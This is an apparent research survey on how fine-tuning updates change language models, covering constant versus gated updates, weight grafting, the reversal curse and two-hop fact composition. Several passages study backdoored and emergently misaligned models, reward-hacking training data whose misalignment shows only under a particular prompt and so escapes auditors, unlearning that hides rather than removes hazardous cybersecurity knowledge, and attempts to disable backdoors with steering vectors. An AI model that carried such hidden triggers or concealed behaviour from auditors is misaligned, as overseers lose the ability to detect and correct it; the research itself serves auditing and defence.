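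Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a layer's attention parameters, whether to biases, full weight matrices or LoRA adapters on them, can add the same nonzero vector to the layer's output for every possible input. The proof relies on the model rescaling activations to a standard size before each part of a layer. If we multiply a layer's inputs by a huge number, attention's output stays the same, because attention receives only the rescaled version. That output is now tiny relative to the residual stream and barely affects the MLP, so any constant addition must come from attention itself. At ordinary sizes, adding this vector to the MLP's input would then have to leave the MLP's output unchanged. An MLP whose output depends on neither the size of its input nor movement along one direction gives the same output for every input, which no useful MLP does. The proof considers activations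 that real prompts may never produce, so it rules out an exactly constant addition but not a nearly constant one.

Even the shift adapter, which adds the same vector b to the activation for every text, affects the output differently from one text to another. Let h(x) be the activation for text x and G the function computed by the rest of the network. If b is small, adding it changes the output by about J(h(x))b, where J(h(x)) is the matrix of G's derivatives at h(x), which varies with the text.

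The frozen layers can supply much of this variation. In one of Gröger and colleagues' tests, the model must answer with the word that an arbitrary 26-row table assigns to the input's first letter. The base model could not have learned the table in pretraining, yet a shift adapter learned the task as well as LoRA did. Only the adapter's vectors were trained, so they must store the table, while the base model's layers select the right row. The adapter adds the same vectors for every input, even though the model gives a different answer for each letter.

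### A reasoning adapter that responds to particular tokens

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai looked for variation in the update itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their adapter makes a rank-1 change to each matrix it modifies, and it has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model.

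| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the adapter solved three fewer than the fully fine-tuned model.

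The adapter changes 448 matrices. At each one, the update is b aᵀ, so a single number, a·x, gives its strength and sign on a given token. The researchers recorded these numbers across the training data. For each matrix, a language model then wrote a short description based on the 64 passages with the strongest responses. One direction responds to the numerals that mark positions in molecule names. The adapter's directions respond more often than the base model's neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the phrases that organise a chain of reasoning.

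The language model judged only 22% of the directions to have a single clear meaning, about the same proportion as for neurons. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together, and the model judged 62% of its features to have a single clear meaning. Another 22% were broad but consistent. Some features are very specific, such as one that is active on "Hmm", one on "is" when it states an equality in a mathematical definition, and one on "closed" in topology. The increase suggests that many concepts correspond to a pattern across several matrices rather than a single direction. But it may partly reflect the autoencoder's design, which keeps only 16 features active per token, because rarely active features are easier to describe.

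These labels don't show how much the update varies. Suppose a·x is 12 on the token "Wait", which makes up one token in a hundred, and 10 on every other token. The strongest examples would all be "Wait", so the direction would get that label. But its constant share would be above 0.999, so a fixed vector could replace it almost perfectly. To show that the direction is gated, researchers would also have to report its strength on ordinary tokens.

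The reasoning gain does not necessarily depend on these token-specific responses either. Sinii and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on mathematics with one constant vector per layer, though they used other models and trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked solutions.

The MLP changes clearly matter. Removing the adapter from all the MLP matrices left the model worse than the base model on one of the three benchmarks, whereas removing the attention parts lowered its accuracy but left it better than the base model. Steering along individual directions was inconclusive. It had no noticeable effect until the strength exceeded 50 times normal, and the model then kept backtracking with words such as "Wait". A label therefore describes when a direction is active, which may differ from its effect on the output.

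### Neurons as gated steering vectors

An MLP already has a natural set of gated parts, its neurons. It first computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, then multiplies each by a fixed vector and adds up the results:

MLP output = n₁(x)d₁ + n₂(x)d₂ + …

The text changes the strength n but not the vector d. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

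Fine-tuning can change when a neuron is active, what it writes, or both. If its strength changes by Δn and its vector by Δd, its contribution to the residual stream changes by

Δn·d + (n + Δn)·Δd.

The first term makes a vector the base model already used appear in new contexts. The second term adds something new, but only on texts where the neuron is active. Even an update confined to the MLP's output matrix is therefore gated, because the base model's neurons determine where each part of it applies.

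Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned traits. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that adapters amplify existing features. They also used the comparison to find the neurons behind a trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that start from the weights. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models.

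An auditor can compare how strongly a neuron activates on any passage in the original and fine-tuned models. Unlike Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, this comparison can show that an old feature now responds to different text.

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the more general ones seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. An auditor who only checks whether the model answers questions on the topic would wrongly conclude that the facts are gone.

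This approach assumes that a neuron's effect has a readable meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that what a neuron writes can be simple even when the texts that activate it are varied. For years, many researchers thought most neurons had no readable effect, because a neuron often responds to unrelated texts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. A neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

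Researchers at the company Goodfire reached similar conclusions. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks, and that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Their test model sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks and through one that is always on. When they kept just the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the specialised sub-networks chosen for each token, and left the always-on one untouched, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

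inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that these sparsity figures come from a single model, which keeps about 18% of its active neurons if we count the always-on sub-network. The post reports tests on 23 models with the same allowance for extra loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them, with the number per token rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. In two other models with specialised sub-networks, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sorted the tokens.

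Nobody could read 286,000 neurons for every token. An auditor of a fine-tune needs to read only the neurons whose contributions changed. There might be far fewer of these, but we can't work out how many from inneratom-ai's counts, which are for whole models. Full fine-tuning may slightly change nearly every neuron's contribution.

### Where in a sentence a new fact is used

Gating also operates within a sentence. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, switch an update on for some tokens and off for others. For a weight matrix W and token t, their model uses

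W + g(t)ΔW,

where g(t) is 1 at the chosen tokens and 0 elsewhere. They can also set g separately for each matrix. Researchers more often copy activations from one model into the other, but that overwrites everything the model had computed up to that point. Grafting changes only the calculation at the chosen place and leaves the earlier results intact.

The experiment used four small models (from the Llama, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 families), fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors appeared in a film together. Given a sentence with the first actor and a phrase such as "stars in a movie alongside", the model had to supply the other actor. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

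Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost none. In some cases one of the places was enough:

- **Enrichment.** With the update on at the actor's name, the model adds the new information there, and the unchanged weights can retrieve it later.
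- **Recall.** With the update on only at the last token, the model finds the answer from a name that the base model processed in the usual way. This worked much better in Gemma and Llama than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

The last token mattered even in a question whose final word was unrelated to acting together, so its importance doesn't depend on a word like "alongside".

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find which matrices store the fact. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order, so it learned the type of sentence but could not answer in the other direction. A second model learned both orders. They then moved matrices from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs and the attention output matrices from the last quarter of the network restored most of the missing accuracy. The rest of attention seemed to matter little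 once a model had learned that type of sentence, so learning a new pair of actors requires less of the update than learning to complete such sentences at all.

The pattern also held, though more weakly, when they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. All the tests concern facts that take one step to retrieve. Mixing two sets of weights sometimes led a model to put most of its probability on "the" or on punctuation, so a failed graft doesn't prove that the missing weights held the fact.

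The experiments show at which tokens this fact depends on the update. The update may also have effects at other tokens that the experiments would miss, such as a change in the model's style or favourite topics, because these would not affect whether it names the right actor. The topic traces on the first tokens of unrelated web pages are one example.

Gröger and colleagues ran a coarser version of this test with adapters for six question-answering and classification tasks on all 18 models. An adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was on only while the model read the input, and 12% when it was on only while the model wrote the answer. In a similar search, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) uses a variant of weight grafting to find which components and token positions transmit traits subliminally.

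### An edit that stops reasoning loops

The best-known result in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) is an edit GPT-6 Astra made to stop a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from repeating the same lines of reasoning. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that Qwen's residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, d, when the model is looping. Astra edited two layers to push the stream in the opposite direction. Such an edit has the rank-1 form −dvᵀ, so its direction is fixed but its strength, v·x, can vary from token to token. Barry noticed that choosing v is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. Astra had spent about eight hours searching for a good solution by trial and error. Two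 runs of a solver, about a minute each, achieved the same result while changing an eighth as many weights.

Barry also found that a steering vector is enough to produce the improvement. The improvement therefore does not seem to require variable strength, which appears to be a by-product of making the change in a weight matrix.

The effect on behaviour still depends on context. The edit cut the share of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. It also raised Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 21.0% to 62.3%, because the model had been looping there too. Astra could do little to improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. "Stops loops" is therefore a much better predictor of where the edit will help than "mathematics", the label its benchmark scores might suggest.

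### Misalignment under one prompt but not another

The setting in which a model was trained can also trigger a behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained small models on examples of reward hacking, in which a program passes its tests without solving the problem. Each example included an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. This was an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model won't show it under other instructions.

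With only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues then mixed in clean examples that used an ordinary assistant prompt, making only 20% of the data bad. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%, and the answers were qualitatively worse. Misalignment didn't change under the assistant prompt, so an auditor who tested the model only as ordinary users see it would miss the increase.

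They explain this with a regression model. If every bad example contains both a task and a trigger, it's impossible to tell from the data which of them goes with the bad behaviour, and training mostly links the behaviour to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger rules out that link, so training links the behaviour to the trigger instead.

For example, suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is the sum of 3w₁ if the task is present and w₂ if the trigger is present, where the 3 makes the task the more prominent feature. The bad examples contain both, so they require 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. The smallest weights that work are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, so the trigger produces a tendency of only 0.1 on an unrelated task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger, which adds the requirement 3w₁ = 0. Now w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the trigger produces the full behaviour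 on any task.

The effect is not specific to misalignment, since it also appeared with subliminally learned backdoors, with archaic bird names and in an image classifier. It complicates the advice to mix unrelated text into the training data of test models. In the false-fact experiments, adding web text weakened the traces researchers could read on ordinary text. But if the added data helps a model learn when the trained behaviour does not apply, weaker traces may mean that the behaviour has become conditional rather than disappeared.

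Emergent misalignment can also appear without a cue. Haseeb and Tahir's models gave misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time without any special prompt from their training. Their data contained only one kind of example, so nothing in it taught the models to limit the behaviour. By Clarke and colleagues' reasoning, mixing bad medical advice with harmless chat would tie the misalignment more closely to medical questions, because the medical subject would then distinguish the bad examples. Researchers could test this by asking the same moral questions with varying amounts of medical content.

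In Cao and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, steering with an averaged activation difference produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did. This may be partly because a steering vector acts on every prompt, while fine-tuned models may apply a misaligned direction only on some. But the researchers also scaled the vectors, so the extra harmful answers may come from the vectors' strength alone.

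Constant vectors have been less successful at switching off backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction taken from general questions about whether the model was behaving deceptively worked no better than random directions. No single vector disabled the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. The failure across a family may only mean that each model uses its own direction, so it is weaker evidence about whether a well-chosen vector could work in one model.

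### When one vector is enough

In the largest study of constant additions, many updates appear to depend very little on context. Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models on 26 benchmarks. At every matrix, they then either replaced the adapter's output with its average or subtracted that average, leaving only the part that varies with the input. The table shows how much of the adapter's gain over the base model remained.

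| What the model learned | Average only | Average removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as repeating the input's last word | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps (a letter cipher and a lookup table) | 74% | 26% |

On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, the two figures add up to far more than 100%, so either the constant vector or the varying part can produce most of the gain by itself. Two other ways of removing the average left even more of the gain, 84% and 75%. The first column alone is therefore not enough to call these adapters constant.

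The importance of the average clearly depends on the type of task. Traits require the same change on every input, and removing the average destroys most of the effect. Transformations require a different answer for each input, but the base model can already repeat a word and needs only a signal to do so. For the maps, which contain information that the base model lacks, the average preserves the least of the effect.

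The amount of pretraining matters for the same reason. Gröger and colleagues taught early versions of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them and the shift adapter with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter did nearly as well as LoRA. The shift adapter's constant vector can bring out an ability the model already has, whereas LoRA could also supply some of what was missing.

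Subliminal learning shows a similar difference between preferences and abilities. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that training on a teacher's number sequences gives the student a single direction that closely matches the one behind the teacher's trait. The alignment grew over training, but stayed at about 0.1 in students trained on neutral sequences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the test to abilities, such as counting letters. On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training did not include, the student was right 11.1% of the time, the base model 0.1% and a steering vector trained directly on the task 0.0%. The vector did as well as the student at copying a small random network's outputs on whole-number inputs, but much worse on the values in between. Tests on familiar inputs would have missed the difference. However, the vector acted at only one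 layer, and vectors at every layer might do better.

The adapter's rank made little difference in Gröger and colleagues' experiments, where average accuracy changed by only 0.003 between rank 1 and rank 64. When they removed the limit on rank, the update became more constant by one measure, with the average making up 95% of the squared length of what the update added, compared with 90% for LoRA. But the average alone preserved only 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% for LoRA. For full fine-tuning they could measure only the activation differences, which were about as constant as LoRA's (a share of 0.81, compared with 0.83).

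High constancy also comes partly from the activations. An adapter with random weights gave changes with an average cosine of 0.84 to their mean on the 17 tasks, not far below the trained adapters' 0.91. This happens because a model's activations have a large part in common. If the average input has a squared length of 9 and the inputs' average squared distance from it is 1, even a random matrix will have a constant share of about 0.9. Training clearly contributes the direction of the change. The trained adapters' average had a cosine of 0.64 with the separately trained shift adapter, compared with 0.06 for the random adapters' average.

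Gröger and colleagues computed each average over inputs from one benchmark, usually at the last token before the answer. Ward and colleagues compared tokens within long chains of reasoning, and a backdoor test compares messages that contain the trigger with messages that don't. The share of an update that is constant depends on the texts compared, so the same update can count as constant in the first comparison and gated in the other two. One vector could replace the basketball model's update on messages both with and without the code only if the base model's own layers detected the code.

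## Testing for unstated consequences of individual facts

An update may also affect the answer to a question asked in one direction but not in the other. Because of the reversal curse, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may correctly answer "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" but not "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Other questions, such as which language people speak in John Doe's city, require a second fact. If the fine-tuned model answers one of these correctly, either the update contains the answer or the model inferred it from something else in the update.

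### Training in one direction and asking in the other

In the standard test, researchers train a model on one form of a fact and test it on the other. They invent the people involved and keep the second form out of the training data. Otherwise, a correct answer would be weak evidence, because the model could have learned it elsewhere. They also train on many paraphrases and test both forms with new prompts, because a wrong answer is informative only if the model has learned the stated fact and can recall it under new wording.

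Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, ran this test on GPT-3 with invented celebrities. One set of 30 facts always put the name before the description, and another put the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases. When the question followed the training order, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7%. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% for the first set and 0.1% for the second. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, to hint that facts can be reversed, didn't help.

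A model might have stored the reverse fact without outputting it, because it is trained to predict text rather than to generate what follows logically from it. Berglund and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct name, which was no higher than that of a random name from the training data. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement when the original is in its prompt, so the problem isn't a general inability to reverse statements.

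These questions reverse the order of the names and often also require the inverse relation, such as "son" for "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two changes separately in small models trained from scratch. Suppose the training text says "Adam is the father of Ben" and never calls Ben anyone's son. When asked who Adam's son is, the best models answered correctly over 95% of the time. They had learned how "father" and "son" are related from thousands of other families, and this question keeps Adam before Ben. They did far worse when asked who Ben's father is, although the training text states that relation. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, so failure to learn the inverse can't be the main cause. When Zhu and colleagues trained models on facts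 about people's jobs written in both orders, the gap nearly vanished.

A rank-1 update shows the effect of order. Let a be the direction for Alice and b the direction for Bob, both of length 1 and at right angles. An update that stores "Alice's husband is Bob" could be b aᵀ. This update is gated on Alice, since it adds (a·a)b = b when the input is a and (a·b)b = 0 when the input is b. To get from Bob to Alice, the model needs a bᵀ, which is a different matrix.

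Researchers who edit single facts in a model's weights face the same problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit can change the forward association without changing the reverse one. It proposes fitting the edit to both ends of the statement.

### Why forward training leaves the reverse weights at zero

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simple transformer has this problem. Their model receives a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband". Its single weight matrix has one column for each possible input and one row for each possible answer. The model scores the answers by adding the columns for the two inputs, up to a constant factor.

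Many matrices would answer the training questions correctly. In this setting, long training with small steps favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that give each correct answer a lead of at least 1. The table shows this matrix for two couples (Alice and Bob, Carol and Dave) after training only on who each woman's husband is. All weights are multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions.

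| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dave | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice" and "husband", the columns add up to −3 for Alice, −3 for Carol, 9 for Bob and −3 for Dave, so Bob scores highest. Because the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", the scores for "Bob" and "wife" are 2 for Alice, 2 for Carol, −2 for Bob and −2 for Dave. Both women score higher than the men, but Bob's wife, Alice, ties with Dave's wife, Carol.

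The Bob and Dave columns are zero because neither man is ever an input during training. Setting their columns to zero therefore changes no training answer, and it can't increase the nuclear norm. If there is a single best matrix, it must have zeros in those columns.

The proof assumes one layer, attention that always weights the two inputs equally, at least two couples and a unique best solution. It also gives every person a separate coordinate, so learning about Alice can't affect what the model learns about Bob. In a pretrained model, the representations of names overlap, and the theorem covers a model trained from scratch rather than an update to an existing one. The theorem therefore explains why gradient descent doesn't push a model to store the reverse fact, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning a large model will never store it.

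The proposed repair, the Identity Bridge, adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They say nothing about who is married to whom, but they change which matrix has the smallest nuclear norm. Leaving aside what the two couples have in common, each couple's weights reduce to four numbers:

| Answer | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | g |
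| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The husband fact and the two identity sentences require the three known entries to be at least 1. The remaining entry, g, represents the reverse fact. If g is 0, the singular values add up to √5, about 2.24. If g is 1, the rows are identical, so the matrix has rank 1 and the sum falls to 2. Storing the reverse fact now gives a smaller sum than leaving it out. The full problem has further terms, but Ma and colleagues prove that g is still positive in its solution.

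They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples. Accuracy on reverse questions stayed at zero with the forward facts alone and rose to about 50% with the repair. But the repair worked only when they replaced plain identity sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" with sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and it worked best when they also repeated each forward fact six times. The reworded sentence never mentions Bob, but replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives the reverse fact, so it is a much stronger hint than the identity statement in the theorem.

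Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. A common mistake was to answer that Bob's wife is Bob, a shortcut the model learned within a few training steps.

### Forward and reverse facts as separate entries

Changing the training objective can also fix the reversal failure. Ordinary training predicts each token from the ones before it, so a model trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" is never trained to predict "Alice" from "Bob". A masked objective trains the model to fill in words hidden anywhere in the sentence.

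*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training setups. In one, the model reads the whole sentence in both directions, as BERT does. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model receives a copy of the sentence with gaps and then predicts the full sentence. The training data included many other facts in both forward and reverse directions, but the test facts only in the forward direction.

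| Test facts | Bidirectional model | Left-to-right model with gapped copies | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, small models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Standard training scored near 0%. The last column shows that the masked objectives work only if they sometimes hide the entity that answers the reverse question. The model apparently has to be trained to produce Alice from Bob, and the reworded Identity Bridge sentence provides something close to that training.

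This could mean that the model stores one fact that it can retrieve from either entity, or that it stores two. To find out, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded MLP activations as the models filled in the missing entity. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the bidirectional model they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. A linear classifier also found no characteristic difference between a fact and its reverse. In the left-to-right model, it couldn't distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts, and in the bidirectional model, it mostly confused them with other facts about the same entity.

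The two activations must differ somewhat, because one has to produce Bob and the other Alice. But unrelated facts also produce different names, so if the two directions shared an entry, their activations should still be closer together than those of unrelated facts. The results favour two separate entries, although the distance measurements used only 20 facts and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link. Someone who decodes "Alice's husband is Bob" from an update should therefore test the reverse fact separately, even if the fine-tuned model answers both questions correctly.

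### How an update produces a consequence it doesn't contain

Other consequences combine the new fact with one the model already has, as in the John Doe example. Feng and colleagues describe "extractive structures" made up of three kinds of components. Informative components store the new fact, upstream components query it, and downstream components process the result.

They found these components in OLMo-7B by swapping weights and activations between the base and fine-tuned models, using a linear approximation to save computing time. For instance, a component counts as informative if giving the base model only that component's new weights makes the correct consequence more likely.

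The location of the important weight changes depends on whether the new fact comes first or second in the chain. The new fact comes first if the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to name the language spoken there. In that case, the important changes are in early and middle MLPs at John Doe's name. The new fact comes second if the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple. The important changes are then in late layers at the last token. Nief and colleagues found the same two locations when they switched updates on at chosen tokens.

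Fine-tuning takes place without information about which kind of question will follow, so Feng and colleagues expected it to store the fact in both places. They tested this by freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. The table gives the correct answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
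|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the stated facts perfectly in the first three rows. Two updates can therefore let the model answer the same direct questions about a fact but differ in which consequences it can infer, because they store the fact in different layers. A decoded label such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" doesn't show which consequences the model can infer. Feng and colleagues also often saw the effect only at certain learning rates.

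### Where the extracting components come from

Feng and colleagues propose that the upstream and downstream components form during pretraining, when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then lower its loss by learning to use the stored fact instead of memorising the consequence separately. This leads to two predictions.

The first is that the order of the data should matter. If a model meets all the consequences before the facts, it has no stored facts to extract and can only memorise the consequences. To test this, they gave each city a random animal and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained OLMo-7B on such facts and consequences in different orders, then fine-tuned it on dax facts about new people and tested it on the matching wug statements.

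Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and consequences mixed together, generalised to the new people. A model trained on the consequences first did significantly worse, although it had learned the same training statements. It still improved a little, so some other mechanism must contribute.

The second prediction is that researchers should be able to move the extracting components from one model to another. Feng and colleagues first trained a model on dax facts, giving weights W_F, and then on their consequences, giving W_FI. The change W_FI − W_F should contain the step from Tokyo to the tiger. They trained another copy on facts that gave the same 80 people different cities, with weights W_F′, and added the change:

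W_graft = W_F′ + (W_FI − W_F).

If the graft contains the step from city to animal, John Doe's animal should now follow from his new city, but if it contains a memorised link between John Doe and the tiger, his animal should still be the tiger. The control is a graft of the change from a model trained on the consequences alone, without the facts they follow from. Lower ranks are again better.

| Model | Animals that follow from the new cities | Animals that follow from the old cities |
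|---|---|---|
| New facts, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| New facts plus graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| New facts plus control | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The graft mostly supplied the step from city to animal, though its rank of 3.30 for the old animals shows some memorisation. The control supplied almost only memorised answers. Both effects also appeared in similarly sized Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

This experiment also shows that a weight update can supply a reasoning step as well as facts. In the John Doe example, the step from Tokyo to Japanese comes from the base model. Here, a weight update supplies the step from Tokyo to the tiger, and that step works on facts from a different update.

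### When both facts are new

Models do much worse when they have to learn both facts from fine-tuning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data had the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 couples, it also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The researchers tested the models on the combined question for the other 243 couples.

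The models had learned the individual facts and did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure prediction loss, it was about the same for the correct city as for a randomly chosen answer.

One possible reason is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage. If this were the only problem, the model should still answer about half the questions correctly by luck. Forcing the marriages into earlier layers than the birthplaces left accuracy at chance. Training the middle layers to represent the spouse didn't help either.

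The models often succeeded in combining two facts when one of them came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model can often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document. A test that puts related facts in the same document would therefore overstate how well models combine facts they learned separately.

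*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small transformers trained on symbols. These models could combine a new first fact with a second fact that had already served as the second step in other training questions, but they always failed when the second fact had only appeared on its own. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result such as "Hay".

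When Zhang and colleagues looped the model, running the same layers twice, the second pass could reuse the lookup from the first. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% with a familiar first fact and 84% with an unfamiliar one. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that an ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of the harder questions, where the intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-step training example.

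Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in natural language in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of one-step questions but only about 1% of two-step ones. Adding two-step statements about some of the people to pretraining raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy stayed at chance for everyone else under all nine ways of writing the extra data. In the most successful version, the models still correctly answered 82% of one-step questions about the people left out, so missing facts can't explain the failure. The extra data helped only if some of it left out the intermediate person, as the test questions do.

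The limit is less strict in pretrained models. OLMo-7B could use a new fact as the second step, though less reliably than as the first. Its pretraining data presumably included many questions of that form. Scale also seems to help, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question.

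### Recovering consequences by reasoning first

All these failures occur when the model has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can recall one fact, write it down and use it to find the next. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on facts about invented categories, equivalent to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers after written reasoning.

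The reasoning model answered questions that combine two facts about as well as a model with the whole training set in its prompt. It did nearly as well on a second set of invented facts, which it had learned in fine-tuning but never practised reasoning about. Training on extra sentences that spell out the consequences gave no such benefit on the second set. Chaudhry and colleagues gave each set its own prompt prefix so that the model wouldn't mention facts from the second set while being rewarded on the first. Without the prefixes, the rewards could have taught it the test answers.

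Reversal was harder. Reasoning helped a lot when the model could reach the answer through other facts, but when it could only invert the stated fact, it had to guess and check. Asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the invented people one by one, recalled what each was known for, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist. Each check went from name to description, which is the direction in which the update stores the fact.

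This strategy beat ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. But it did much worse than putting the facts in the prompt. The model often made mistakes when checking a name, and it could only check names it generated, so the researchers had also trained it to output random names from the list. Searching 120 names is feasible, but searching the millions of people in a large model's training data would be much harder.

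Checking a fact can also be easier than recalling it when no search is involved. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) found that models that struggle to name a parent's child can still recognise the relation when asked about it from child to parent. A test that only requires models to produce names would not detect this recognition.

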